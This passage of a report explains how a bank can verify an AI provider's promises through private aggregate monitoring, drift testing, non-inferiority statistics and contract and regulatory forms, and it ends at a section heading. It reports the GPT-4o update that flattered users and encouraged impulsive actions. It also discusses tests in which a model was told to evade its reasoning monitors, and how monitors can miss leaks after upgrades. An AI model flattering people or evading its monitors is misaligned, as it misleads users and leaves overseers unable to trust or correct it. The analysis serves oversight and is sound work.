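Clio has no mathematical limit on what its descriptions can reveal. *Differential privacy* provides such a limit by adding random noise, so that a report looks much the same with or without any particular record. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that produces reports like Clio's with this guarantee.

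Urania also groups similar conversations, but it adds noise when it chooses the centre of each group. It then adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that appear too small. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the group's description from the most common keywords, without access to the conversations, so it cannot repeat private details from them.

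The noise removes a lot of useful information. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio that had no formal guarantee. Urania captured 72% of the copy's topics at the weakest privacy setting they tested but only 8% at the strongest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The losses may be uneven, since a small increase in privacy removed 11% of the summaries but reduced topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy grouping excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't determine which.

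A language model acting as judge rated Urania's remaining descriptions better than the copy's in 62 to 70% of comparisons. But in a separate test it gave both systems an average of less than 1.4 out of 5, so neither summarised the conversations well.

Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its image generator to do, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026). Researchers also use it as a standard for comparison with newer systems. *SHIP* (2026) includes it among five methods with strict guarantees, and *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) uses a baseline modelled on it.

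### The limit on finding one user

Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, but a bank customer may have dozens. A stronger guarantee covers a user's whole record. A reporting system is ε-differentially private for users if adding or removing everything one user typed changes the probability of any report by at most a factor of e^ε. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one user, and any set S of possible reports,

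Pr[report on D is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[report on D′ is in S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.72.

For a simple total, the system can limit each user's contribution and then add noise. If each user can add at most one to the total, standard noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. With ε = 1, the report might show a true total of 412 as 411 or 414.

This guarantee also limits what an investigator can find. Suppose she wants to know whether a certain fraudster is among the users, and decides beforehand which reports would make her raise an alarm. If he isn't among them, one of those reports appears with probability α, her false alarm rate. If he is, the definition allows that probability to rise by at most a factor of e^ε:

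probability of finding him ≤ e^ε · α

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, an analyst who accepts a false alarm rate of 0.1% has at most a 0.27% chance of detecting a lone misuser from the report. Raising alarms at random at the same rate would give her a 0.1% chance. No algorithm can exceed the 0.27% limit, because it follows from the privacy guarantee. A provider that promises this level of privacy for all its monitoring therefore can't reliably find a lone misuser.

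Someone who uses several accounts has less protection. Removing k accounts one at a time can change the probability by a factor of e^ε at each step, so the ceiling becomes e^(kε) · α:

| Coordinated accounts | Highest possible chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 7 | No limit from this formula (it gives 110%) |

Repeated reports weaken the guarantee in the same way. Seven weekly reports, each with ε = 1, can reveal as much about one user as a single report can about seven accounts. The provider should therefore state ε for the whole period, not just for each report.

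Urania's settings look weaker under this formula. Adding up the allowances for all its steps gives ε = 5 for the strongest setting and 17 for the weakest. Even the strongest setting therefore allows a 15% chance of detecting a single conversation at a 0.1% false alarm rate, plus δ, an additional term in Urania's guarantee. The weakest sets no useful limit. The guarantee doesn't rule out this much leakage, but Urania may reveal less in practice.

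The actual chance of detection can also be far below the ceiling. Suppose five coordinated accounts each ask a question that about 400 other customers ask each month. Chance alone often moves that total by 20, so an increase of five is hard to notice. A test with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would detect the accounts about 0.2% of the time, even though the ceiling is 15%. If the report doesn't count that type of question, it doesn't help the investigator.

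Clio has no such ceiling, but it has a similar weakness. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### What the bank can learn

Aggregate reports are useful for detecting changes in how often a fairly common problem occurs. Suppose the assistant handles a million conversations a month and an upgrade doubles its leak rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. A classifier catches half of the leaks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other conversations. The number of flags rises from about 5,500 to about 6,000 a month, an increase much larger than the typical chance variation of about 75.

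Differential privacy hardly affects this result. With ε = 1 and at most five flags per customer, the noise has an average size of 5. The bank would almost certainly notice the increase, but it would still have to find the cause. The upgrade might have made the assistant worse, or customers might have started asking more questions about joint accounts, where it was already prone to leaks.

The same report can't show whether the assistant told one woman about another customer's clinic bill. Even if the classifier caught that leak, the report would show only one more flag among several thousand. Clio would drop a cluster that contained only her conversation. Differential privacy guarantees that a report would look almost the same without her. The bank can therefore use aggregate reports to check whether leaks have become more common, but not whether it has kept its promise that the assistant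 will never leak.

The guarantee covers each user's contribution, not the people or organizations they discuss. It protects the man who paid the bill only because his details appear in one or two customers' records. The clinic gets weaker protection if hundreds of customers mention it.

Aggregate reports, like the other kinds of monitoring, can't prove which snapshot is running or show whether an employee read a prompt. With Clio, for instance, a small number of authorised Anthropic employees can open the conversations behind a cluster.

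### Checking that a published figure is true

A provider could report fewer leaks because it improved the assistant, weakened the classifier, left out a bad week or invented the number. The bank can check the figure for its own assistant if it keeps the conversations and has access to the classifier. If it counts 5,500 flags and the provider reports 4,000, noise with an average size of 5 can't explain the difference.

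With the bank's agreement, a supervisor without access to the conversations could test the reported total by inventing customers and staging conversations containing leaks that should trigger the classifier. Five staged leaks would be too few, because the noise and chance variation that hide a fraudster would hide them too. If 500 didn't noticeably raise the total, the supervisor would have good reason to doubt that total.

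Running the whole calculation in a TEE would provide more direct evidence. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a Google system that does this for data from many devices. A language model inside the TEE extracts features from each transcript, such as its topic, and the system releases only noisy totals. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, outsiders can inspect all the processing on the server. In slides for a June 2026 talk, Tandon (2026) of Google reported a privacy guarantee of ε = 1 per user for discovering which labels to report, and said neither the analyst nor the system's operator can see the data.

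Another Google design relies less on the hardware. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* combines TEEs with cryptographic aggregation, which lets a server compute a total without access to the individual values. In a simple version, one device adds a random number to its value and another subtracts the same number, so the random number cancels out in the sum.

For the bank's leak report, the attestation would have to cover the code that adds the noise and everything that determines what the classifier flags. The bank could then check that the provider hadn't changed how it counts leaks between two reports. But the attestation would prove only that the program processed its input correctly, so the provider could still leave out conversations from a week with many leaks. The bank could detect this for its own traffic by having the program sign the number of conversations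 it received, then comparing that number with its own count.

### A true total that hides a problem

Suppose the provider reports that leaks fell from 1,000 to 800 a month after an upgrade, and every check confirms both figures. Leaks involving ordinary accounts fell from 900 to 600, but those involving joint accounts doubled from 100 to 200. The overall improvement is real, but customers with joint accounts are worse off.

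The bank would see this if it asked for separate totals for each type of account. It could also split the totals by branch, language and age group, but each group would then contain fewer leaks and the same amount of noise. A group with three leaks a month could easily appear to have none, or ten. The bank should therefore choose a few groups before the upgrade, based on where a leak would do the most harm, and make each one large enough for a change to stand out from the noise.

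## Testing whether a new version keeps earlier commitments

In the last example, leaks on joint accounts doubled after an upgrade, but the bank saw this in its figures only after customers had started using the new version. The bank would rather test the new version and find such a change while customers are still using the old one.

The bank has to compare verdicts on the two versions' answers rather than the answers themselves, because a new version will word almost every answer differently and even the old one may not give exactly the same answer twice. For each test prompt, a grader decides whether each version's answer meets the commitment, and the bank looks at how those verdicts have changed.

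Even then, "the commitment still holds" can mean different things. In the strict sense, the new version must pass every prompt the old one passed. A version that passes more prompts overall can easily fail this test. If the old version passes 980 of 1,000 prompts and the new one passes 985, the new one may have fixed 15 old failures but failed 10 prompts that used to pass. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls such new failures negative flips.

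A looser reading is that the pass rate hasn't fallen by more than an agreed amount. This suits a promise to explain mortgage terms correctly, since nobody expects perfection, but not a promise never to reveal another customer's data. The second promise sets a fixed standard, which the new version has to meet however badly the old one did.

### Snapshots, aliases and silent changes

If the bank's software requests a snapshot, the bank decides when to move to a new version and can test it first, whereas with an alias the provider decides and the bank may first learn of the change from its customers. A snapshot only postpones the change. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reported in 2023 that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months before developers had to update.

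The bank knows when to retest after an announced update, but not after a silent change. Silent changes can affect even a snapshot, because its name usually fixes the weights but not the serving software, the filters or the rules that decide how long the model reasons. The bank should therefore keep testing a snapshot after approving it. If a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model, that is a separate problem, for which the bank needs receipts or recomputation.

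### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of behavioural drift is now a piece of history. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. Some of GPT-4's results changed enormously:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Saying correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
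| Counting "happy numbers", defined by a sum of squared digits | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Giving a direct answer to a sensitive question | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| The same, with a well-known jailbreak | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Giving an opinion in a survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Writing code that runs as delivered and passes its tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Answering questions that take several steps of research | 1.2% | 37.8% |
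| Answering US medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.1% |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. On prime numbers, for instance, it improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. AI as Normal Technology objected that the study showed a change in behaviour, not in ability. A model acquires its abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat for each update. Companies regularly do cheaper fine-tuning afterwards, which affects which of those abilities the model uses.

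The prime-number test was the clearest example. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When AI as Normal Technology tested 500 composite numbers, the model's March version nearly always guessed "prime" and its June version nearly always guessed "composite". Accuracy had fallen in the original test because the model's default answer had changed.

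In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test, and the results support much of the objection. The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% on primes and rose from 70.4% to 99.8% on composites.

But the March version got 70.4% of the composites right, so it can't have been answering "prime" every time. The results probably differ because the critics' composites were harder. The critics had removed every number with a factor below 30, whereas more than half of ordinary composites in that range are even and so easy to recognize. The March version also gained from reasoning in writing, scoring 59.6% without it and 84.0% with it. The June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June.

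The result for code is similar. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. With those marks removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version. GPT-4 had probably improved at programming, but any software that ran its answers directly would have broken. Such a change matters to a customer with a contract whether or not the model's underlying ability improved.

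Zou, who co-wrote the paper, later told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. The bank only needs to know about the handful of behaviours it promised its customers.

### Drift under an unchanged name

Chen and colleagues compared snapshots that had different names. Several studies from 2026 report that a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes one of these studies, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

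Some evidence suggests that models also change under fixed names. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated GPT-4o snapshot to grade AI agents. The effect under study was strong across eight runs in May and zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation, although a change in the serving software might have had the same result. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one day passed every test, while the one it wrote the next day failed a test. This is much weaker evidence, because the model might have written different functions even on the same day.

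*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives more detail about what had changed. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, and in all runs when the researchers later repeated the work. One of the measured biases had halved and a related one hadn't changed, so a single overall score might not have shown the drift at all.

To tell drift from chance, the bank first has to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between March and June. When they ran the same version twice, its answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the change. Kaplan calls this kind of comparison a null test and criticises earlier drift studies for not stating how small a change they could detect. Anyone who reports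 "no change" should state how large a change their test could have missed.

Kaplan also found that reasoning can hide real drift. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates have the same effect. But if the bank might shorten the assistant's reasoning to save money, it should test new versions with reasoning both on and off.

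### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollout finished the next day. By 27 April OpenAI could see that the new version was too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

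OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update generally did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it launched the update.

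The live comparison was a poor check for sycophancy, since people tend to like flattery. A bank that judged its assistant by customer ratings could likewise approve a version that tells customers their risky investments are wise. The standard tests missed the fault because a comparison between versions covers only the behaviours that someone thought to test, and nobody had included sycophancy.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update properly because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future and to list their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but outsiders can confirm only some of them.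 They can see whether OpenAI announced an update, for example, but not whether a tester's doubts blocked a launch.

### Showing that a version is not worse

Suppose the bank agrees with its provider that a new version's pass rate may be at most one percentage point lower than the old one's. Accepting the new version whenever a test finds no significant fall would reward weak testing, because a small or noisy test rarely finds a significant fall even when the pass rate has dropped.

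A *non-inferiority test* requires evidence that the new version isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The bank estimates the difference between the two pass rates, subtracts an allowance for chance, and accepts the new version only if the result is still within the margin. Drug trials use the same method to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment isn't much worse than the standard one.

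*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule matters. In one example, a new version's score has fallen by 0.20, four times the permitted 0.05. With a noisy test, the rule "accept unless we detect harm" accepts this version 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule accepts it less than 0.1% of the time. In a simulation with 32 groups of test cases, where the score on one group had fallen slightly more than permitted, the first rule accepted the version in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%.

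The number of prompts depends on four choices. Let p be the pass rate the bank expects from both versions and m the margin. The bank also chooses how often it will tolerate accepting a version that has fallen by the full margin (here 5%), and how often an equally good version should pass (here 80%, the test's power). The normal distribution turns these two rates into the numbers 1.645 and 0.842. The bank then needs, for each version,

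n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 2p(1 − p) / m²

With p = 98% and m = 1 point, this is

n = 6.185 × 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.01² ≈ 2,400

Suppose the bank runs 2,400 prompts on each version and the old one fails 48. If the new one fails 53, the observed fall is 0.2 points and the true fall could plausibly be as large as 0.9, so the new version passes. If it fails 58, the true fall could be 1.1 points, so it doesn't pass, even though a test for significant harm would not detect a problem.

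Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed, to about 9,700 per version. If the new version is actually half a point worse, the bank would also need a much larger test, about 10,900 prompts per version, to have an 80% chance of accepting it under the one-point margin.

Using the same prompts for both versions usually saves work, because an unusually hard set then affects both equally. If the verdicts differ on only 2% of prompts, half in each direction, about 1,240 shared prompts are enough. The prompts have to be independent. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question but counts them as one unit, because a model that fails one will probably fail the others. So 2,400 prompts made from 400 questions provide much less evidence than 2,400 separate ones.

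A one-point fall from 98% to 97% raises the failure rate by half, from 2% to 3%. The bank needs a much tighter margin for serious failures. If the old assistant leaks in 0.05% of test conversations, the bank needs roughly 25,000 conversations per version to rule out a doubling.

The bank should also separately test each group it cares about, such as customers with joint accounts. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every group has to pass, the bank can use the ordinary 5% limit for each one without raising the overall risk of accepting a bad version. However, good versions fail more often. If an equally good version has an independent 80% chance of passing in each of eight groups, it passes all eight only 17% of the time.

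That gives the provider a reason to keep trying. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer who tested 100 candidate versions, all slightly below the required standard, on the same data. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. When they made the test stricter to account for the number of candidates, the figure fell to 3.0%. The provider should therefore choose one candidate before the bank's test, and if it fails, the bank should test its replacement on new prompts.

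### Ten small losses

Passing this test ten times doesn't show that the tenth version is nearly as good as the first. If every upgrade may lose one point against its predecessor, ten upgrades may lose ten:

98% → 97% → 96% → … → 88%

The failure rate rises from 2% to 12%, even though no single upgrade breaks the rule. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this problem biocreep.

The remedy is to compare every version with a fixed baseline, such as the snapshot the bank first approved. The total permitted loss is then one point, however many upgrades there are. The bank can raise the baseline if a later version is clearly better, but it shouldn't lower the baseline after a bad one.

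Testing against both the baseline and the previous version is better still. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for software that sorts text into categories, reuses one fixed test set for every version. In its trial, it compared four versions in sequence and flagged 16 declines in behaviour, some of them in versions that were better overall. Comparing each version with the previous one helps to find which upgrade caused a problem, while comparing it with the baseline shows how much the assistant has lost in total.

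A fixed baseline is harder to use once the provider has retired the original snapshot. The bank can keep the old answers and verdicts, or replace the comparison with a fixed minimum, such as a pass rate above 97%. If a new version's true pass rate is 98%, the bank would need about 1,600 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 97%.

### When the test wears out

Reusing the same prompts for years makes versions easy to compare, but the comparison gradually becomes less reliable. If the prompts reach the provider's training data, or if developers adjust the model until it passes them, the score improves even if the assistant's behaviour with customers does not. A contract that forbids training on the bank's prompts reduces this risk, as does running the test in a TEE that hides it from the provider.

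Tests also become outdated. Mortgage terms change, so last year's correct answer may now be wrong, and attackers invent tricks that last year's test doesn't include. A test can also become too easy. If every version scores 100%, the bank learns little about which are closer to failing.

Fresh prompts solve most of these problems if the bank runs them on both the baseline and the new version, since both face the same unfamiliar questions. A core of old prompts still helps catch known faults that return. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company used both approaches for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, checking it against jailbreaks from earlier testing and launching new automated attacks.

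The grader can change too. If it is a language model and its provider's update makes it stricter, the new assistant will look worse. Kaplan points out that a grader's biases largely cancel if the same grader scores both versions. When the bank has to replace its grader, it should have the new one regrade the baseline's stored answers.

### The monitor needs a new test as well

A monitor that worked on the old version may not work on the new one. Suppose the old assistant leaks 100 times a month and the monitor catches 90 of the leaks. The new assistant leaks 150 times a month, but the monitor catches only half of them because the assistant phrases its answers and reasoning differently. The bank sees detected leaks fall from 90 to 75 and wrongly concludes that the upgrade reduced leaks.

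A similar concern applies to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder for a monitor to identify bad behaviour from what the model writes and does. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned and less likely to break safety restrictions. A customer who heard only the second finding might wrongly assume that the old monitors were still good enough.

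The finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it doesn't show that Astra hides anything in ordinary work. But the problem may grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more capable. It based this on two indirect signs, which it acknowledged are imperfect: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how much they can control what they write.

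Competition could make this worse. Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy Astra's new architecture and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard. OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. The bank could ask its own provider to report the results of such an evaluation for each new version.

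The bank can also test the monitor by staging leaks of invented customers' data on both versions and comparing how many the monitor catches. If the bank expects a detection rate of 90% and accepts a margin of five points, it needs about 450 staged leaks per version. It should check the false alarm rate too, because a new writing style could easily double the number of alarms its staff must review. Checks that don't depend on written reasoning, such as the gateway's log, need less attention.

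### An old version that is no longer safe

Keeping the old version until the new one passes is a good rule as long as the old version is acceptable. Suppose a researcher publishes a trick that makes assistants reveal sensitive details about people who send money to a customer. As with the clinic bill, the gateway doesn't stop it. The trick works on the old version in 30% of attempts and on the new one in 5%. But the new version has just failed the mortgage test, with 58 failures against 48.

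Zhang and colleagues' procedure would keep the old version, since a version can't be worse than itself. This reasoning works for a limit on how much quality may fall, but it doesn't help with a commitment never to leak. Neither version meets that commitment, and the old one leaks six times as often as the new one.

The bank should probably switch to the new version and send mortgage questions to its staff for a while. It could repeat the mortgage test on new prompts. If the true fall is 0.4 points, as the first test suggested, about 7,400 prompts per version would give the new version an 80% chance of passing. The provider would have to keep the old version available for the comparison, even though it should no longer answer customers.

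## Rules that bind successive versions

Testing a new version protects the bank only if the provider must act when the version fails. The parties have to agree on that obligation before the upgrade, when nobody knows how the new version will behave. The provider can't guarantee that behaviour, but it controls which models it deploys. A promise that every future version will explain mortgage terms correctly therefore makes sense only as a promise not to deploy a version that fails, or to compensate the bank for deploying one.

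### Five forms of commitment

A promise about future versions can take at least five forms, which differ in what would break them and who would notice.

| Form | Example at the bank | What counts as a breach | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The agreed snapshot answers every request until 31 March | An answer from any other version | The bank, with receipts or recomputation |
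| Minimum standard | Every version explains mortgage terms correctly at least 97% of the time | A version with a lower true rate | The bank, by testing, though never with certainty |
| Procedure | No version answers customers until it passes the agreed tests | A skipped step, even if the new version is good | Anyone with complete records of tests and releases |
| Class of models | The same terms apply to every model that meets a definition | Leaving out a model that meets it | Whoever can measure what the definition refers to |
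| Notice before change | The provider announces every change 30 days ahead | A change without an announcement | The bank, if attestation covers whatever changed |

A promise to keep the version fixed is the easiest to check, but it ends when the provider retires the snapshot, which is when the bank most needs protection. A promise to meet a minimum standard can last for years, but the provider may break it in good faith because its own tests can miss a fall in quality.

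The provider can follow a procedure exactly and still deliver a worse assistant. For example, an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users passed the tests the company had at the time. Requiring notice still leaves the provider free to change anything, and notice helps the bank only if the bank can act on it. Thirty days' notice is too short if moving to another provider takes six months.

The bank's fourth commitment, that the other three will still hold after upgrades, doesn't specify any of these forms. If an upgrade made leaks more common, the provider could say it followed its usual procedure, and the bank could say it was promised a result. A better contract would combine the forms. It would require the old snapshot to stay in service until its successor met a minimum standard on agreed tests, require enough notice to run those tests, and define which future models the terms cover.

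### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices have a similar problem, because a regulator approves a device as it is and the manufacturer then wants to improve it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan for an AI-enabled device include three parts:

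1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
3. an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan describes without a new application for each one. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that this may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

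Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans and wants to retrain it every year. In its plan, the company could specify which scans it will add, which test it will run, and the lowest detection rate it will accept. The impact assessment would cover, for instance, how many healthy patients might have a biopsy if false alarms increased. The company can release a retrained version that passes the test, but the plan doesn't authorise releasing one that fails or that is also meant to detect fractures.

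The plan sets a procedure and a minimum standard, and an outside body approves both before anyone has seen the results, so the manufacturer can't switch to an easier test after its new version fails the agreed one.

This works best for changes that the manufacturer can describe. Retraining a specialised tumour detector has fairly predictable effects, but replacing a general language model can change every answer at once. A plan to install whichever model is newest would give a regulator very little to assess.

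### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the starting question is whether a changed system still counts as the one its provider assessed. High-risk systems need a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains what happens when someone changes the system afterwards. CERRE is a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

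Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change is a *substantial modification* if the initial assessment didn't foresee or plan it and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment, but EU guidance on product rules doesn't require companies to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

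The Act also has a specific rule for systems that continue to learn in use. According to the text of *Article 43.4* on myctrl.tools, changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as automatic adaptation. A new snapshot doesn't fit that description well, because a company trains it separately and then installs it. The bank would probably have to rely on the general definition and show that it had planned for new snapshots in its initial assessment.

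CERRE discusses a similar case: the vendor of a recruitment tool replaces its underlying general model with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated, so companies have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. A group of businesses complained that the definition of substantial modification remains vague, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines in June 2026.

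### The bank's upgrade under the AI Act

If the bank let its assistant assess whether customers can afford a mortgage, the assistant would probably be high-risk once those duties start in December 2027. The Act would treat the bank as the provider of the resulting system because the bank gave a general model this purpose, even though another company runs the model. As the provider, the bank would have to judge changes that it didn't make.

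The bank could include an upgrade plan in its initial assessment, using the FDA's three parts. The planned change is a switch to a later snapshot from the same company, with the same tools, data and purpose. The method is to run both versions on past applications with known outcomes. Accuracy may fall by at most one percentage point overall and two for any listed group. The impact assessment covers customers who might lose a home because of a wrong refusal or take on too much debt because of a wrong approval.

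When the new snapshot arrives, the result could be any of these:

- The snapshot stays within the limits. The bank has a good argument that it planned the change, so it installs the snapshot and files the results.
- Accuracy for self-employed applicants falls by three points. The plan doesn't cover this, so the bank keeps the old snapshot or has the new system assessed.
- The snapshot passes, but it can also fetch tax records on its own. The plan assumed the same tools, so the bank has to switch off the new one or assess it.

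A substantial modification can also happen without an upgrade. If the bank starts using the same snapshot to decide which job applicants to interview, it has changed the system's purpose, even though every digest in the attestation stays the same.

An update that stays within its own plan can still affect other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, one hospital system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses the score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. After a planned update improves the first system, the second may perform worse even though it hasn't changed, because the scores no longer mean what they did when its maker tested it. The bank should therefore also test any fraud check or other system that uses the assistant's output.

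### Covered Models, a commitment to a class

The policy behind the dispute over 30-day retention illustrates a commitment to a class. Anthropic applies it to "Covered Models", which are substantially more capable than earlier generations and pose an elevated risk if misused. It designated Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, versions 5.1 of both on 31 August, and versions 5.2 on 9 November. The same retention rule applied each time, on Anthropic's platform and on other companies' clouds. A customer who had read the policy in June could have predicted the default terms for November's models.

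But Anthropic decides which models belong to the class. Under the policy, it "may designate" a model, and no test score makes a model qualify automatically. Outsiders could see that a capable model was missing from the list but would struggle to prove a breach.

The policy is also much less firm about not keeping prompts, which matters most to customers with zero data retention (ZDR), than about keeping them. Retention is the default for the whole class, while the exemption for some customers is temporary and Anthropic can withdraw it. A bank that relied on the exemption could later have its prompts retained.

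A rule can also define the class of models it covers by a more measurable boundary. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, but outsiders can't easily count the operations, and a dangerous model trained with less computation would fall outside the law. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the AGORA database of AI laws, directs the state's Department of Technology to consider external verifiability when it recommends changes to the definition.

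### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models that reached stated levels of capability, including levels that no model had yet reached. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this version implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

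Anthropic (2026) explained that the capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

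Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe two more of the company's reasons. If Anthropic paused alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a capability level, because crossing one could lead to a costly pause.

Anthropic kept its current safeguards as commitments but turned some of the more demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a public list of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months.

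According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, responded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly called the policy binding more than a dozen times.

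Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Reporting a high risk will attract less scrutiny than breaking a pledge to pause. But they never thought a pause was likely. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a promise it wouldn't keep.

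That is a good defence of the new text, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on the old one. The pledge covered future models, and Anthropic could withdraw it before those models existed, without anyone else's consent. A similar promise in the bank's contract would be stronger, even with milder wording, if the provider needed the bank's agreement to change it.

### What California's SB 53 makes enforceable

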